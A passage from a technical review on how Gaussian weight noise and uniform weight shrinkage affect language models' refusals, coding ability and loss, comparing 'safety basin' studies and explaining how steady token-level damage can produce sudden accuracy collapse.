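For the soft definition, each draw instead combines a fresh set of noise with one test item, and the draw succeeds if the model's answer to that item is right or safe. The lower limit then applies to the noisy model's average score.

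Chen and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of directions form strict basins at one noise level, and more than 65 per cent at twice that level. The first figure supports their claim that most random directions are "nearly identical", but the second supports it less well, since the model may have degraded in up to about a third of directions by then. Both figures describe the flat part of the curve, so they don't show whether the cliff comes at the same noise strength in every direction. LLaMA2's opposite replies at +0.25 and −0.25 give some reason to doubt that it does. If the cliffs were spread out, performance could drop sharply in each direction while the average over many directions sloped gently.

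Random directions are also a special case. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety basin is much narrower along the directions in which harmful training moves the weights.

### Noise levels that don't agree

The noise levels in the statistical test are hard to reconcile with the rest of the work. In the main text, Chen and colleagues report the safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. In the appendix that describes the test, they report the same result at σ = 0.03 and cite the main text for it. They also report there that 90 and 65 per cent of directions formed strict basins at σ = 0.01 and 0.02, respectively, although they describe the strict test as covering noise only up to 0.003.

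The larger numbers can't be in the same units as the published scores. Qwen2.5-7B has lost its ability to code by a noise level of 0.006. Noise of 0.03 would move its weights by a distance of about 2,510, which is farther than the 1,821 between Qwen2.5-7B and its math version. It is hard to see how a model could still refuse nine in ten harmful requests after that. A misplaced decimal point would explain most of the conflict. Dividing the three levels by ten gives 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, which fit both the main text and the safety score, which holds steady up to 0.001. Chen and colleagues don't confirm this, so 0.003 is the more reliable figure, and the noise levels for the strict basin percentages are uncertain.

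### Converting between the two studies

Converting Chen and colleagues' σ into Peng and colleagues' relative noise strength requires r, the root-mean-square weight. Neither group gives r, but the distances between models allow a rough estimate. If two models are 1,821 apart, at least one must be about 910 or more from the point where all weights are zero. Dividing by the square root of seven billion gives r ≥ 0.011 for that model. This bound applies to Qwen2.5-7B if its weights are about as large as those of its math counterpart. If the two models' weights were unrelated, the same distance would imply r = 0.015. The third value in the table, 0.02, is a common standard deviation for a transformer's weights before training.

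| Assumed r | σ = 0.003 (edge of the safety basin) | σ = 0.006 (coding at zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.015 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Coding ability would then disappear at a relative noise strength between 0.3 and 0.55. Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA2 stopped writing fluently beyond 0.4, and they describe language models in general as completely broken beyond 0.5. So the two studies may well have damaged their models by similar amounts, though they seem at first to differ by a factor of about a hundred.

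The agreement is loose, partly because the two kinds of noise differ. Peng and colleagues added the same relative amount of noise to every layer, whereas equal absolute noise affects the matrices with the smallest weights most. The models also differ. At σ = 0.01, the loss of Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2-style model had barely risen, whereas Qwen2.5-7B already fails to write working programs at noise well below that level. Part of this contrast comes from comparing loss with a pass-or-fail score, and part could come from larger weights in the small model, but separating the two effects would require r for both models.

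### Uniform noise

Both groups used Gaussian noise. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation should have nearly the same effect, so Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability would start to decline at uniform noise of about ±0.004 and be lost entirely at about ±0.010. In Peng and colleagues' units, a relative noise strength of 0.5 corresponds to uniform errors of up to 87 per cent of the typical weight.

The embedding table is one place where these predictions might fail. The model looks up each token's first vector as a row of this table, so each number in the vector carries one random error instead of a sum of many. Unlike uniform noise, Gaussian noise would occasionally change one of those numbers by a large amount. But the next layer adds up thousands of these numbers, so the difference should mostly disappear there.

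### A later use of the safety basin

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the safety basin as a measuring tool in research on further training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, they computed VISAGE scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models that Chen and colleagues had damaged. They used 100 random directions, whereas Peng and colleagues had used three. Before any further training, Qwen scored 78.5 and Llama 67.7.

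Using so many directions makes each score more reliable, but Bach and colleagues didn't independently replicate the sharp edge that Peng and colleagues reported. They took it as an established finding and built their method on it. They also chose the range of noise separately for each model, so their scores can't be compared with LLaMA2's 85.3, or even safely with each other.

Comparing one model before and after training is more informative. Bach and colleagues trained copies of each model on 3,000 harmless examples of people asking for help and getting it. When they picked the examples at random, Qwen's score dropped from 78.5 to 57.0 and its attack success rate rose from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent, while Llama's score dropped from 67.7 to 52.8. Training on examples that called for unusually large changes to the weights lowered Qwen's score further, to 48.8, and a plot of that copy's attack success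 rate shows a narrower basin. A short round of ordinary training can therefore change how much random noise a model's refusals survive, even when nothing in the training data is harmful.

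## Is the sudden collapse real, or does the measurement create it?

At a noise level of 0.006, Qwen2.5-7B solves none of its coding exercises, so the collapse is real for anyone who needs working code. Its cause is disputed. Something in the model may fail suddenly as the noise grows, or the damage may grow steadily and only look sudden because the test marks each program as a pass or a fail.

Peng and colleagues saw general ability fade, while Chen and colleagues saw it collapse and attributed the difference to how ability was scored. When Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a benchmark that scores likelihood (the probability a model gives to the right text), the curve was smooth. The basin appeared mainly when the model had to write an answer.

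This may not be the whole explanation. MMLU scoring usually checks whether the option the model gives the highest probability is correct. If Peng and colleagues scored their three subjects that way, their items were also pass-or-fail, but each depended on one token instead of a whole written answer. The length of the answer could then matter as much as the kind of score.

Perplexity has no pass/fail threshold, but it can also rise steeply. In Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2-style model, it rose from about 40 at noise level σ = 0.02 to about 440 at σ = 0.03.

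### What noise does to one token

Noise in the weights shifts the logits, but the most probable token flips only when the shift is large enough to close its margin over the other tokens. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the share of positions where the top token flipped in 802 damaged copies of 19 open models. The damage included Gaussian weight noise, rounded weights and deleted layers. Felicio ran each copy on the same text as the original model, so a flip couldn't change the text that followed.

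About half of all shifts widen the margin instead of closing it. For small damage, the flip rate is therefore roughly

flip rate ≈ f × D / 2

where D is the average size of the shift in the margin and f is the density of margins near zero. If one token in 100 has a margin below 0.1, then f is 0.1. An average shift of 0.1 flips about 0.5 per cent of tokens, and a shift of 0.2 flips about 1 per cent. So the flip rate grows in proportion to the noise, without a cliff, even though each token either flips or doesn't.

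Felicio compared the flip rate with two continuous measures. One was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. It closely matched the flip rate, with a median ratio of 1.05. At the level of single tokens, a pass-or-fail count and a continuous measure give nearly the same curve, so pass-or-fail scoring can't create a cliff on its own.

The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, is the average drop in log-probability that the damage causes on tokens drawn from the original model. When the damage is small, KL grows with its square, so doubling the noise doubles the flips but quadruples the KL. Loss behaves similarly near a well-trained model, so even a smooth loss curve starts out flat. The loss of Chen and colleagues' small model had risen by 0.02 at σ = 0.005 and by 0.08 at 0.01, four times as much, as the square predicts. At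 0.02 it had risen by 0.63, about twice the prediction. By then the damage was no longer simply proportional to the noise, and loss has no pass mark that could have created this effect.

### How steady damage can produce a cliff

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. Suppose each answer has a hidden continuous score Z, and a benchmark reports only how often Z is above a threshold τ:

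A = P(Z > τ)

If every answer reaches τ at the same noise level, A drops in one step, even if Z declines smoothly. If the answers reach τ at widely different noise levels, A declines gradually. The collapse is therefore sudden only when answers fail at about the same amount of damage, which long answers tend to do.

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and one wrong token ruins it. Each token has one rival and the same margin over it, and the noise adds an independent Gaussian error to each margin. A token flips if the error makes its margin negative. If each token flips with probability q, the answer survives with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰.

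| Margin divided by the standard deviation of its error | Chance that a given token flips | Chance that all 200 tokens survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1% |

The noise only doubles from the top row to the bottom row. A single token in the bottom row still has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, but the full answer is almost certainly wrong.

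The ratio used earlier, the noise that removes 90 per cent of a score divided by the noise that removes 10 per cent, is 1.4 for this answer. For one token it is about 13, if the score is measured down to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two candidates. For an answer with ten crucial tokens it is 2.8. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score had a ratio of 1.8, which the same calculation gives for about 35 crucial tokens. That is a plausible number for a short program, though the match doesn't prove that the collapse came about this way.

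Extra length matters less once an answer is long. Half of 200-token answers survive when the error's standard deviation is 0.37 times the margin, and half of 2,000-token answers survive at 0.29 times the margin.

### Where real text departs from the example

The example assumes equal margins, independent errors and no recovery from a mistake. All three assumptions are wrong for real models, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

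The margin between the top two tokens varies widely. In Felicio's models, a median of 1.16 per cent of positions had an exact tie at the 16-bit precision of the logits, so almost any damage could flip them. At other positions, the top token has hardly any competition. *Precision on Demand* (2026), which compares high- and low-precision copies of a small model, measures flips by uncertainty and by type of token. It separates numbers and operators from ordinary words because a wrong number or operator can directly change the answer to a maths problem, while a different word often doesn't matter.

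*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) rounded the weights and activations of Llama2-70B to four bits and found that MMLU answers changed mostly where the margin was small. Correct answers had larger margins on average, so they changed less often than incorrect ones. This helps explain the flat floor of a basin, because the first answers to change are often already wrong, and changing them doesn't lower accuracy and may even correct some. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy was the same before and after compression, although many answers had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Similar switches could have occurred in Chen and colleagues' tests, where scores stayed constant.

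A real token also has thousands of rivals. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, measure a token's safety by its margin-to-spread ratio M, the average gap between the right logit and the wrong ones divided by the standard deviation κ of the wrong ones. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s hits every logit, the expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the right one is at least

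M² / (M² + 1 + 2s²/κ²)

With M = 5 and s = κ, the bound is 89 per cent. It doesn't guarantee that the right token stays on top, since a single rival above it is enough to change the output. But M was strongly correlated with robustness to weight noise in the language models that Li and colleagues trained, so a margin measured relative to its surroundings seems to help predict how well a model withstands damage.

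The independence assumption fails because the weight noise is drawn once, and the model uses the same corrupted matrices for every token in an answer. If the inputs to a weighted sum at two positions are the vectors x and x′, the correlation between their errors equals the cosine of the angle between x and x′, so similar inputs receive similar errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats the formula (1 − r)ˡ, where r is the error rate and l the output length, as naive for a related reason, which is that attention processes the tokens repeatedly through fixed query and key matrices. Because errors are shared, whole answers stay correct more often at high noise than the table suggests, so accuracy averaged over many draws of the noise would fall more gradually.

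Models can also recover. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises the familiar argument that a 1 per cent error rate per token leaves only 37 per cent of 100-token outputs correct. It points out that models routinely correct themselves partway through, and it attributes most of the risk to a few key tokens:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k of the n tokens are key, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens. Suppose only ten of the 200 tokens in the example are key and errors in the others never matter. At a margin of 2.5 times the noise, 94 per cent of answers survive, compared with 29 per cent when every token must be correct. At a margin of 2 times the noise, 79 per cent survive, compared with 1 per cent.

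Perplexity scores each token after a correct passage, so it doesn't measure whether a model recovers from its own errors or accumulates them. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that a language model's entropy rate, essentially the logarithm of its perplexity, had a correlation of 0.9997 with its average error per step. The paper argues that perplexity misses the errors that build up when a model reads its own output. Two damaged models with equal perplexity could therefore write answers of very different quality.

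### Why refusal could fall off a cliff too

Long answers can't easily explain the sharp edge of the safety basin, because a model usually settles whether to refuse in its first few words. The shared noise offers another explanation. Along one random direction, the margin in favour of refusing request i is approximately

mᵢ + αcᵢ

where mᵢ is the undamaged margin, α the noise strength and cᵢ the effect of that direction on the request. If cᵢ is negative, refusal fails at α = mᵢ/|cᵢ|. The 80 test requests share a system prompt and a chat format, and refusals tend to open in the same way, so the values of cᵢ may well be similar. Many requests would then fail at nearly the same α.

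On this account, the same noise should weaken refusal in one direction and strengthen it in the opposite one. LLaMA2's opposite replies to the virus request at −0.25 and +0.25 fit this, but they come from one request. It also can't explain why Peng and colleagues' basins have walls on both sides. At higher noise the model stops producing sensible text in either direction, and their phrase search counts gibberish as a successful attack.

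### Does changed wording show that the basin is more than a threshold?

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a basin is only a threshold effect. They accept that choosing the top token contributes to its shape, but argue that the basin also reflects a deeper property, which they call semantic stability. Inside the basin, a damaged model's wording changes while its answers stay correct. If the noise were merely too weak to flip any token, the text would be identical to the original model's.

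One test used a single AdvBench prompt, which asks for a strategy to hack into a government database. The prompt was given to nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with noise added to its weights. Each copy always chose the most probable token, so only the noise could change the reply. All nine refused. One declined to help with "that request" and explained that such hacking is illegal, and another went on to offer advice on cybersecurity.

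This rules out the simplest threshold account, in which no token flips inside the basin. It also refutes the assumption that any changed token ruins the reply. But a threshold account in which tokens have unequal margins predicts the same result. Choices of wording are often close calls, so they flip under slight noise, while the decision to refuse has a large margin and survives. The replies that Chen and colleagues print fit this account, since the original and all five noisy replies open with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and diverge only after that. A threshold on the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses would be enough to produce them.

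The test also covers only one request and one kind of answer, a refusal, which is easy to rephrase without changing its meaning. A changed token is much more likely to matter in a maths solution or a program, and maths and programming are the abilities that collapsed.

The noise level Chen and colleagues give, σ = 0.01, is also a problem, because the same model could no longer write a working program at 0.006. If the figure is right, the model was far outside its coding basin, and its fluent refusals don't help explain why coding holds steady at lower noise. Their other noise levels suggest a misplaced decimal point, in which case the true value may be 0.001, where the refusal score was still perfect. The evidence would then be about the inside of the basin, as they intended, but wouldn't show what happens at its edge.

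Semantic stability may still be real. A model that can reach a right answer by several routes should tolerate more noise than one that has memorised a single sequence of tokens. Showing this would require many maths and coding problems, a record of the first token that changed in each, and a count of how often the final answer was still right.

### The same dispute about sudden gains

Researchers had already debated a similar question about emergent abilities, which small language models lack and which appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the researcher's choice of metric creates the apparent jump. One of their examples is addition. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models gradually got more digits right, but a test that requires the whole sum gives no credit unless every digit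 is right. The same arithmetic applies to the 200-token answer, except that there accuracy falls with damage instead of rising with model size.

The argument that the measurement creates the sudden change has held up only in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored multiple-choice questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth, and is 0.75 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options. Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only after the models' loss had fallen below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the resulting definition, which calls an ability emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. That definition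 no longer requires a sudden change, so it doesn't settle whether the change is sharp.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks show jumps even under continuous metrics. It also criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues decide what counts as emergence. Their score divides the total gain by the median gain between successive models. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent therefore get 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is below the cut-off despite the leap from 20 to 90.

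The most useful evidence for the noise question comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). An exact-match test fails if even one token is wrong, so its continuous equivalent is the highest loss on any single token of the right answer. The researchers trained small models to add, using many random seeds, and plotted this worst-token loss. The losses still formed separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, so pass/fail scoring alone couldn't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including KL divergence and word length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

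None of this carries over directly, since larger and smaller models differ in ways that a noisy copy and its original don't. But the question should be easier to settle for noise. Each point on a scaling curve is a separately trained model, while an experimenter can add noise to a single model in arbitrarily small steps and repeat each step with new random draws.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

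The shape of an accuracy curve won't decide the matter. *NoisyCoconut* fitted S-curves to its accuracy results that account for at least 94 per cent of the variation, but a threshold on steady damage and a genuine break in the model could both produce such a curve. The explanations make different predictions about what happens underneath:

| Measurement on one model | If steady damage and scoring create the cliff | If the model itself breaks |
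|---|---|---|
| Worst-token loss as noise rises | Climbs steadily through the cliff | Jumps at the cliff |
| Order in which answers fail | Smallest margins first, relative to the shift | Large and small margins fail together |
| Same skill tested with short and long answers | Short answers fade more gently | Both collapse at the same noise level |
| Worst-token loss for one problem over many noise draws near the cliff | One spread-out group | Two groups, nearly intact and ruined |

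The measurements should all use the same model, noise draws and test items. Otherwise, if a small GPT-2-style model degrades smoothly and Qwen2.5-7B collapses suddenly, the difference could have nothing to do with scoring. The results should also include a curve for each noise direction, because averaging the curves could hide a sudden drop.

Running the damaged model in two ways would show how much of the sudden collapse comes from early errors causing later ones. In the first run, the model receives the correct answer so far at every step and predicts only the next token. In the second, it continues from its own output. If the correct token still ranks first throughout the first run but the second run fails, early mistakes are causing the later ones. If both runs fail at the same noise level, the noise has damaged the model's knowledge of the answer itself.

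Results on continuous measures also need a stated tolerance. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) defines a critical noise level as the σ at which loss has risen by a chosen amount, such as 0.5, and varies that amount to check that its conclusions don't depend on it. By interpolation, the loss of Chen and colleagues' small model rises by 0.5 at a σ of about 0.018. Measuring Qwen2.5-7B's loss would show whether it is still low at σ = 0.004, just before the coding cliff, and whether it has risen sharply at σ = 0.006.

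## What happens when all the weights are shrunk toward zero?

Task scores and loss can diverge when noise damages a model, and they can diverge completely when every weight shrinks by the same factor λ. In the simplest networks, the answers stay the same however much the weights shrink, while the loss rises to about that of random guessing. Transformers behave differently because their normalisation layers cancel part of the shrinkage and leave the rest unevenly distributed.

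### A network without normalisation layers

Suppose a network has L layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and passes them through ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network has no biases, the learned constants that many networks add to their weighted sums.

Multiplying every weight by λ makes the first layer's sums λ times as large. ReLU passes the factor on, because ReLU(λs) = λ · ReLU(s) for any positive λ. The second layer applies shrunken weights to shrunken inputs, so its output is λ² times its old size. Every further layer contributes another factor of λ. For a network f with weights θ and input x, the logits are therefore

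f(x; λθ) = λᴸ f(x; θ)

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) use this property in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* to study what happens as weights grow, but the property applies equally when they shrink.

With λ = 0.9 and 12 layers, λᴸ is 0.28, so cutting the weights by 10 per cent shrinks the logits to 28 per cent of their original size. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "mat", "floor" and "moon" become 0.56, 0.28 and 0. The probability of "mat" falls from 0.67 to 0.43 and the probability of "moon" rises from 0.09 to 0.24, but the three tokens stay in the same order. A program that always picks the most probable token would therefore write the same text as before.

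Users of chat models can get the same effect by raising the temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Shrinking this network's weights by 10 per cent is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to 3.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that a higher temperature always makes a single prediction more uncertain, and that every option becomes equally likely as the temperature approaches infinity. It also shows that temperature is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top choice.

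The flattening does more harm with a realistic vocabulary, because thousands of unlikely tokens each gain a little probability. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 higher than that of each of its 31,999 rivals, which gives it a probability of 99 per cent. After the 10 per cent cut in the weights, its lead falls to 4.2 and its probability to 0.2 per cent. The token still ranks first, but the loss on it rises from 0.01 to 6.1. A cut of only 3 per cent would have halved its probability.

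More uncertainty about each token doesn't guarantee more varied text, and Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that a higher temperature makes language models more diverse. For example, a hypothetical model might start 90 per cent of its replies with a word that 1,000 equally likely endings can follow, and the other 10 per cent with a word that has only one possible ending. A high temperature would make the two openings nearly equally common, so almost half of the replies would be identical.

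The simple rule doesn't hold for networks with biases. If the biases shrink along with the weights, the bias in layer 12 falls to 90 per cent of its size, while the weighted sum it is added to falls to 28 per cent. The biases then have more influence relative to the sums, which can change the top choice. The connectionist networks that Guest and colleagues damaged had bias inputs, so the thresholds they found under weight scaling don't conflict with the formula.

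### Following the factor through a transformer

In the usual design, a normalisation layer comes before every attention block and every feed-forward block, and one more comes before the final matrix. Owen, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training*, give the formula for RMSNorm, a common type:

RMSNorm(h) = γ · h / √(mean of hᵢ² + ε)

Here h is the incoming vector, γ is a set of learned multipliers called gains, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If h shrinks by half, so does the square root, and the result stays the same.

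*Spherical Perspective on Learning with Normalization Layers* (2020) explains that when a normalisation layer directly follows a neuron's weighted sum, the loss depends only on the direction of that neuron's weights, not their length. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) applies this idea to transformers by assuming that multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number leaves the loss unchanged. It calls this a strong idealisation and lists things that break it, including the unnormalised last layer and residual connections, which add each block's output to a running vector instead of replacing the vector.

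The following results are derived rather than measured. They assume a transformer with RMSNorm, no biases and gated feed-forward blocks, in which all the matrices are scaled but the RMSNorm gains are not.

- The vectors in the embedding table are now λ times their old size.
- Attention receives a normalised input of the usual size. The query and key matrices each contribute a factor of λ, and an attention score is the product of a query and a key, so the scores shrink by λ².
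- The value and output matrices contribute a factor of λ each, so what attention adds to the running vector also shrinks by λ².
- A gated feed-forward block multiplies the outputs of two matrices together and passes the product through a third, so its contribution shrinks by about λ³.
- The last normalisation layer restores the running vector to its standard size, and the final matrix then multiplies the logits by λ.

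| Quantity | Factor | At λ = 0.9 | At λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | λ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Attention scores | λ² | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Attention output | λ² | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Feed-forward output | about λ³ | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Logits, for a given final vector | λ | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The feed-forward factor is approximate because one of the two outputs passes through SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, before they are multiplied. Halving a SiLU input of 2 leaves 41 per cent of the output instead of 50, and halving an input of −2 makes the output slightly larger in magnitude.

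With normalisation, the overall flattening of the logits no longer depends on the number of layers. At λ = 0.9 the final matrix alone would reduce a lead of 15 to 13.5, and the right token would have a probability of 96 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent in the 12-layer network without normalisation. At λ = 0.5 its probability would be 5 per cent. These figures are correct only if the final vector still points in the same direction, and it won't, for the reasons given in the other rows of the table.

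### Blurred attention and a shifted balance

Attention turns its scores into proportions with a softmax, so shrinking the scores raises the temperature inside every attention block. Suppose an attention head, one of several parallel units in a block, scores one relevant token 8 higher than the other 999. The head gives that token 75 per cent of its attention. At λ = 0.9 the lead falls to 6.5 and the share to 39 per cent. At λ = 0.5 the lead is 2 and the share is 0.7 per cent, so the head's output is close to an average over the whole text.

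A head with a larger lead would resist shrinking better. With a lead of 30, it would still give the relevant token 64 per cent of its attention at λ = 0.5. Merrill and colleagues found indirect evidence that many trained heads have large leads. They multiplied all the weights of several pretrained transformers by 1,000, which in theory makes each head attend only to its highest-scoring tokens. In T5 and XLNet, two language models from 2019, the final layer's vectors kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the originals. In RoBERTa the similarity was 0.65. Enlarging the weights would have changed the vectors more if the heads had previously spread their attention widely over tokens with slightly different scores. We can't infer from this how far the same heads could shrink, because a lead can be large enough for this test and still be too small to matter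 at a quarter of its size.

The second change is in the balance of the running vector, where feed-forward contributions shrink most and embeddings least. Suppose the margin of "mat" over "floor" is the sum of three contributions: −1 from the embedding of the last word, +0.5 from attention and +2 from the feed-forward blocks. The total is 1.5 in favour of "mat". After shrinking, it is

−λ + 0.5λ² + 2λ³

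and the final normalisation and matrix multiply this by a positive number, which can't change its sign. The margin still favours "mat" at λ = 0.9 but favours "floor" at 0.5, and the change comes at about 0.59. No temperature setting can repair this. The example also leaves out the damage that builds up when each block receives an altered mixture from the blocks before it.

As λ approaches zero, the embedding outweighs everything else in the running vector because it shrinks most slowly. The most likely next token then depends only on the last token of the text. The probabilities also become nearly equal, so sampling picks tokens almost uniformly at random.

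The derivation fails at very small λ because of ε. If the entries of h are about 0.02 before shrinking and ε is 0.00001, ε is 2.5 per cent of the mean square and has little effect. At λ = 0.1, the mean square of the shrunken embedding is smaller than ε, and the normalised vector is about half its usual size.

### Whether to shrink the gains

Strictly, shrinking all the weights includes shrinking the gains, because they are learned weights too. There are very few gains, but *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) finds that they substantially affect how well language models train. In the design described here, the gains directly scale the input to the next matrix, so shrinking both has the same effect on that matrix's output as shrinking the matrix twice.

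If the gains were shrunk too, queries and keys would each scale by λ², so attention scores would scale by λ⁴, attention output by λ³ and feed-forward output by about λ⁵. The logits would scale by λ² instead of λ. Attention scores would fall to 66 per cent of their original size at λ = 0.9 and to 6 per cent at λ = 0.5. Anyone who scales "all the weights" in an experiment therefore needs to state whether they included the gains, since leaving them out makes the model look much more robust.

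The gain in the last normalisation layer acts as a temperature setting because no later normalisation cancels it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that in models with a billion weights, trained without the usual pressure to keep that gain small, the logits kept growing past 100 billion tokens of training.

### The few direct measurements

Very few studies have directly tested shrinking on language models, and none seems to have published a curve for a whole model as the scaling factor on its weights falls step by step from 1 toward zero. The closest test, in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026), shrinks a single matrix. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús first replaced each matrix's values with a small set of shared ones, usually 16 to 64, which raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B slightly, from 8.64 to 9.08. They then changed the shared values in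 the gate matrix of layer 10's feed-forward network and measured perplexity again.

| Change to the one matrix | Llama 3.1-8B | Compressed Llama 3B | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.08 | 12.32 | 27.52 |
| Halved | 9.18 | 12.46 | 28.25 |
| Doubled | 9.59 | 13.10 | 30.58 |

Halving the matrix raised perplexity by 1 per cent in the two larger models and by 3 per cent in the smallest. These results are for layer 10 alone, although Aizpurua and colleagues at one point describe them as global, as if they had changed every layer. They chose layer 10 partly because the early layers are so sensitive that they would dominate the comparison.

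Aizpurua and colleagues attribute the small effect to normalisation, which they say absorbs a change of scale. They also found that after the halving, the next block's normalised vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to the originals. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the gate matrix's output passes through the rest of the feed-forward block and joins the running vector before any normalisation layer. Halving the matrix therefore roughly halves that block's contribution relative to the others. A 32-layer model has 64 such contributions, so losing half of one may not matter much.

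Another of their tests supports this reading. They raised the size of every value in the gate matrix to the power 1.5 and kept its sign. This makes small numbers smaller, and it reduced the standard deviation of the weights in Llama 3.1-8B to about a sixth. A block with such a small gate matrix can contribute very little, yet perplexity rose only to 9.37, so the model hardly depended on that contribution.

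The opposite change, raising the same values to the power 0.5, made the standard deviation about seven times as large, and perplexity reached 1,160. When Aizpurua and colleagues rescaled the new values to the original mean and variance, perplexity returned to 9.09. So enlarging one matrix can severely harm a model, because the enlarged block can overwhelm the contributions of the others.

None of this shows what happens when all the matrices shrink together. Halving one gate matrix halves one block's output, whereas halving every matrix would cut every feed-forward block's output to about an eighth and make attention less focused throughout the model. Aizpurua and colleagues tested changes to several layers by replacing the shared values with random ones in the same order. With two blocks altered, perplexity in all three models was more than 100,000 times its normal value. When they corrected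 the mean and variance of each matrix, Llama 3.1-8B stayed within 1.6 times its normal perplexity with 56 per cent of its blocks altered. So a model can evidently tolerate a change of scale in one layer but fail when such changes accumulate. But the random values also shifted the average weight, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking.

### Shrinking as a step in training

Researchers often shrink weights on purpose and then resume training. Ash and Adams introduced the method, called shrink-and-perturb, in 2020 for networks that have to keep learning from new data. It multiplies the old weights by λ and adds Gaussian noise:

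new weights = λ · old weights + noise

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models*, built larger language models from small ones. They copied the small model's matrices into larger ones, filled the new positions with zeros, multiplied the result by 0.4 and added noise at the strength normally used to start the larger model. When training resumed, the enlarged model's loss jumped above the small model's, but it was still well below that of a model started from random weights. Multiplying by more than 0.6 made activations unstable as the models grew wider.

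*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covers models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights. The enlarged models recovered the small model's loss within a few training steps. The best values of λ were about 0.2 to 0.4. With λ near 1, the old weights dominated the new ones, and with λ near zero, too little of the original training was left. So a model can lose most of its ability when its weights are shrunk and still hold information that makes further training faster.

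That information helped training more than an intact output did. The 2026 study compared the method with HyperCloning, which enlarges a model without changing its initial outputs. When each method grew a model from 77 million to 287 million weights, the shrunken model's loss early in training was 3.14, compared with 4.18 for HyperCloning. By the end, the losses were 1.67 and 1.69.

Neither study measures the effect of shrinking alone, because two other changes happen at the same time. The noise in the 2026 study has a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the model's width, which is 0.036 for a width of 768. If the original weights had a root-mean-square of 0.05, shrinking them to 0.4 of their size would reduce this to 0.02, which is smaller than the noise. Padding a vector with zeros also lowers its mean square, so a normalisation layer makes the original entries larger,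 by a factor of 1.4 when the width doubles. The loss when the model is enlarged could come from any of the three changes.

Shrinking can also be a routine part of training. Owen and colleagues repeatedly rescaled each matrix of a one-billion-weight LLaMA model to a target standard deviation during training. Combined with a different weight initialization, this raised scores on common benchmarks by up to 4.6 per cent and reduced extreme activations. Further training can compensate for such changes, but a model shrunk after training gets no further updates.

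### Networks that shrink when averaged

The best evidence for the temperature effect comes from a different experiment, which averages the weights of two networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers separately and gave the merged network the mean of each pair of weights. They found that in very wide networks the merged layer ℓ computes approximately

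(1/2)ˡ × (output of network A + output of network B)

where the exponent is the layer number ℓ. The averaged matrix contains half of A's weights and half of B's. In a wide network, A's weights hardly respond to the signals that B's weights produce, and the reverse is also true. Each network's signal therefore passes through its own weights at half strength, as if λ were 0.5, and halves again at every layer. In an 11-layer network without normalisation, the factor would be 1/2,048.

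The merged networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals but had a much higher loss, as the formula λᴸ predicts. Ito and colleagues then multiplied all the logits by one constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test images. This removed almost all the excess loss on the other images. In their widest networks, the excess loss that remained was between 0.01 and 0.09, and accuracy was between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points below that of the originals.

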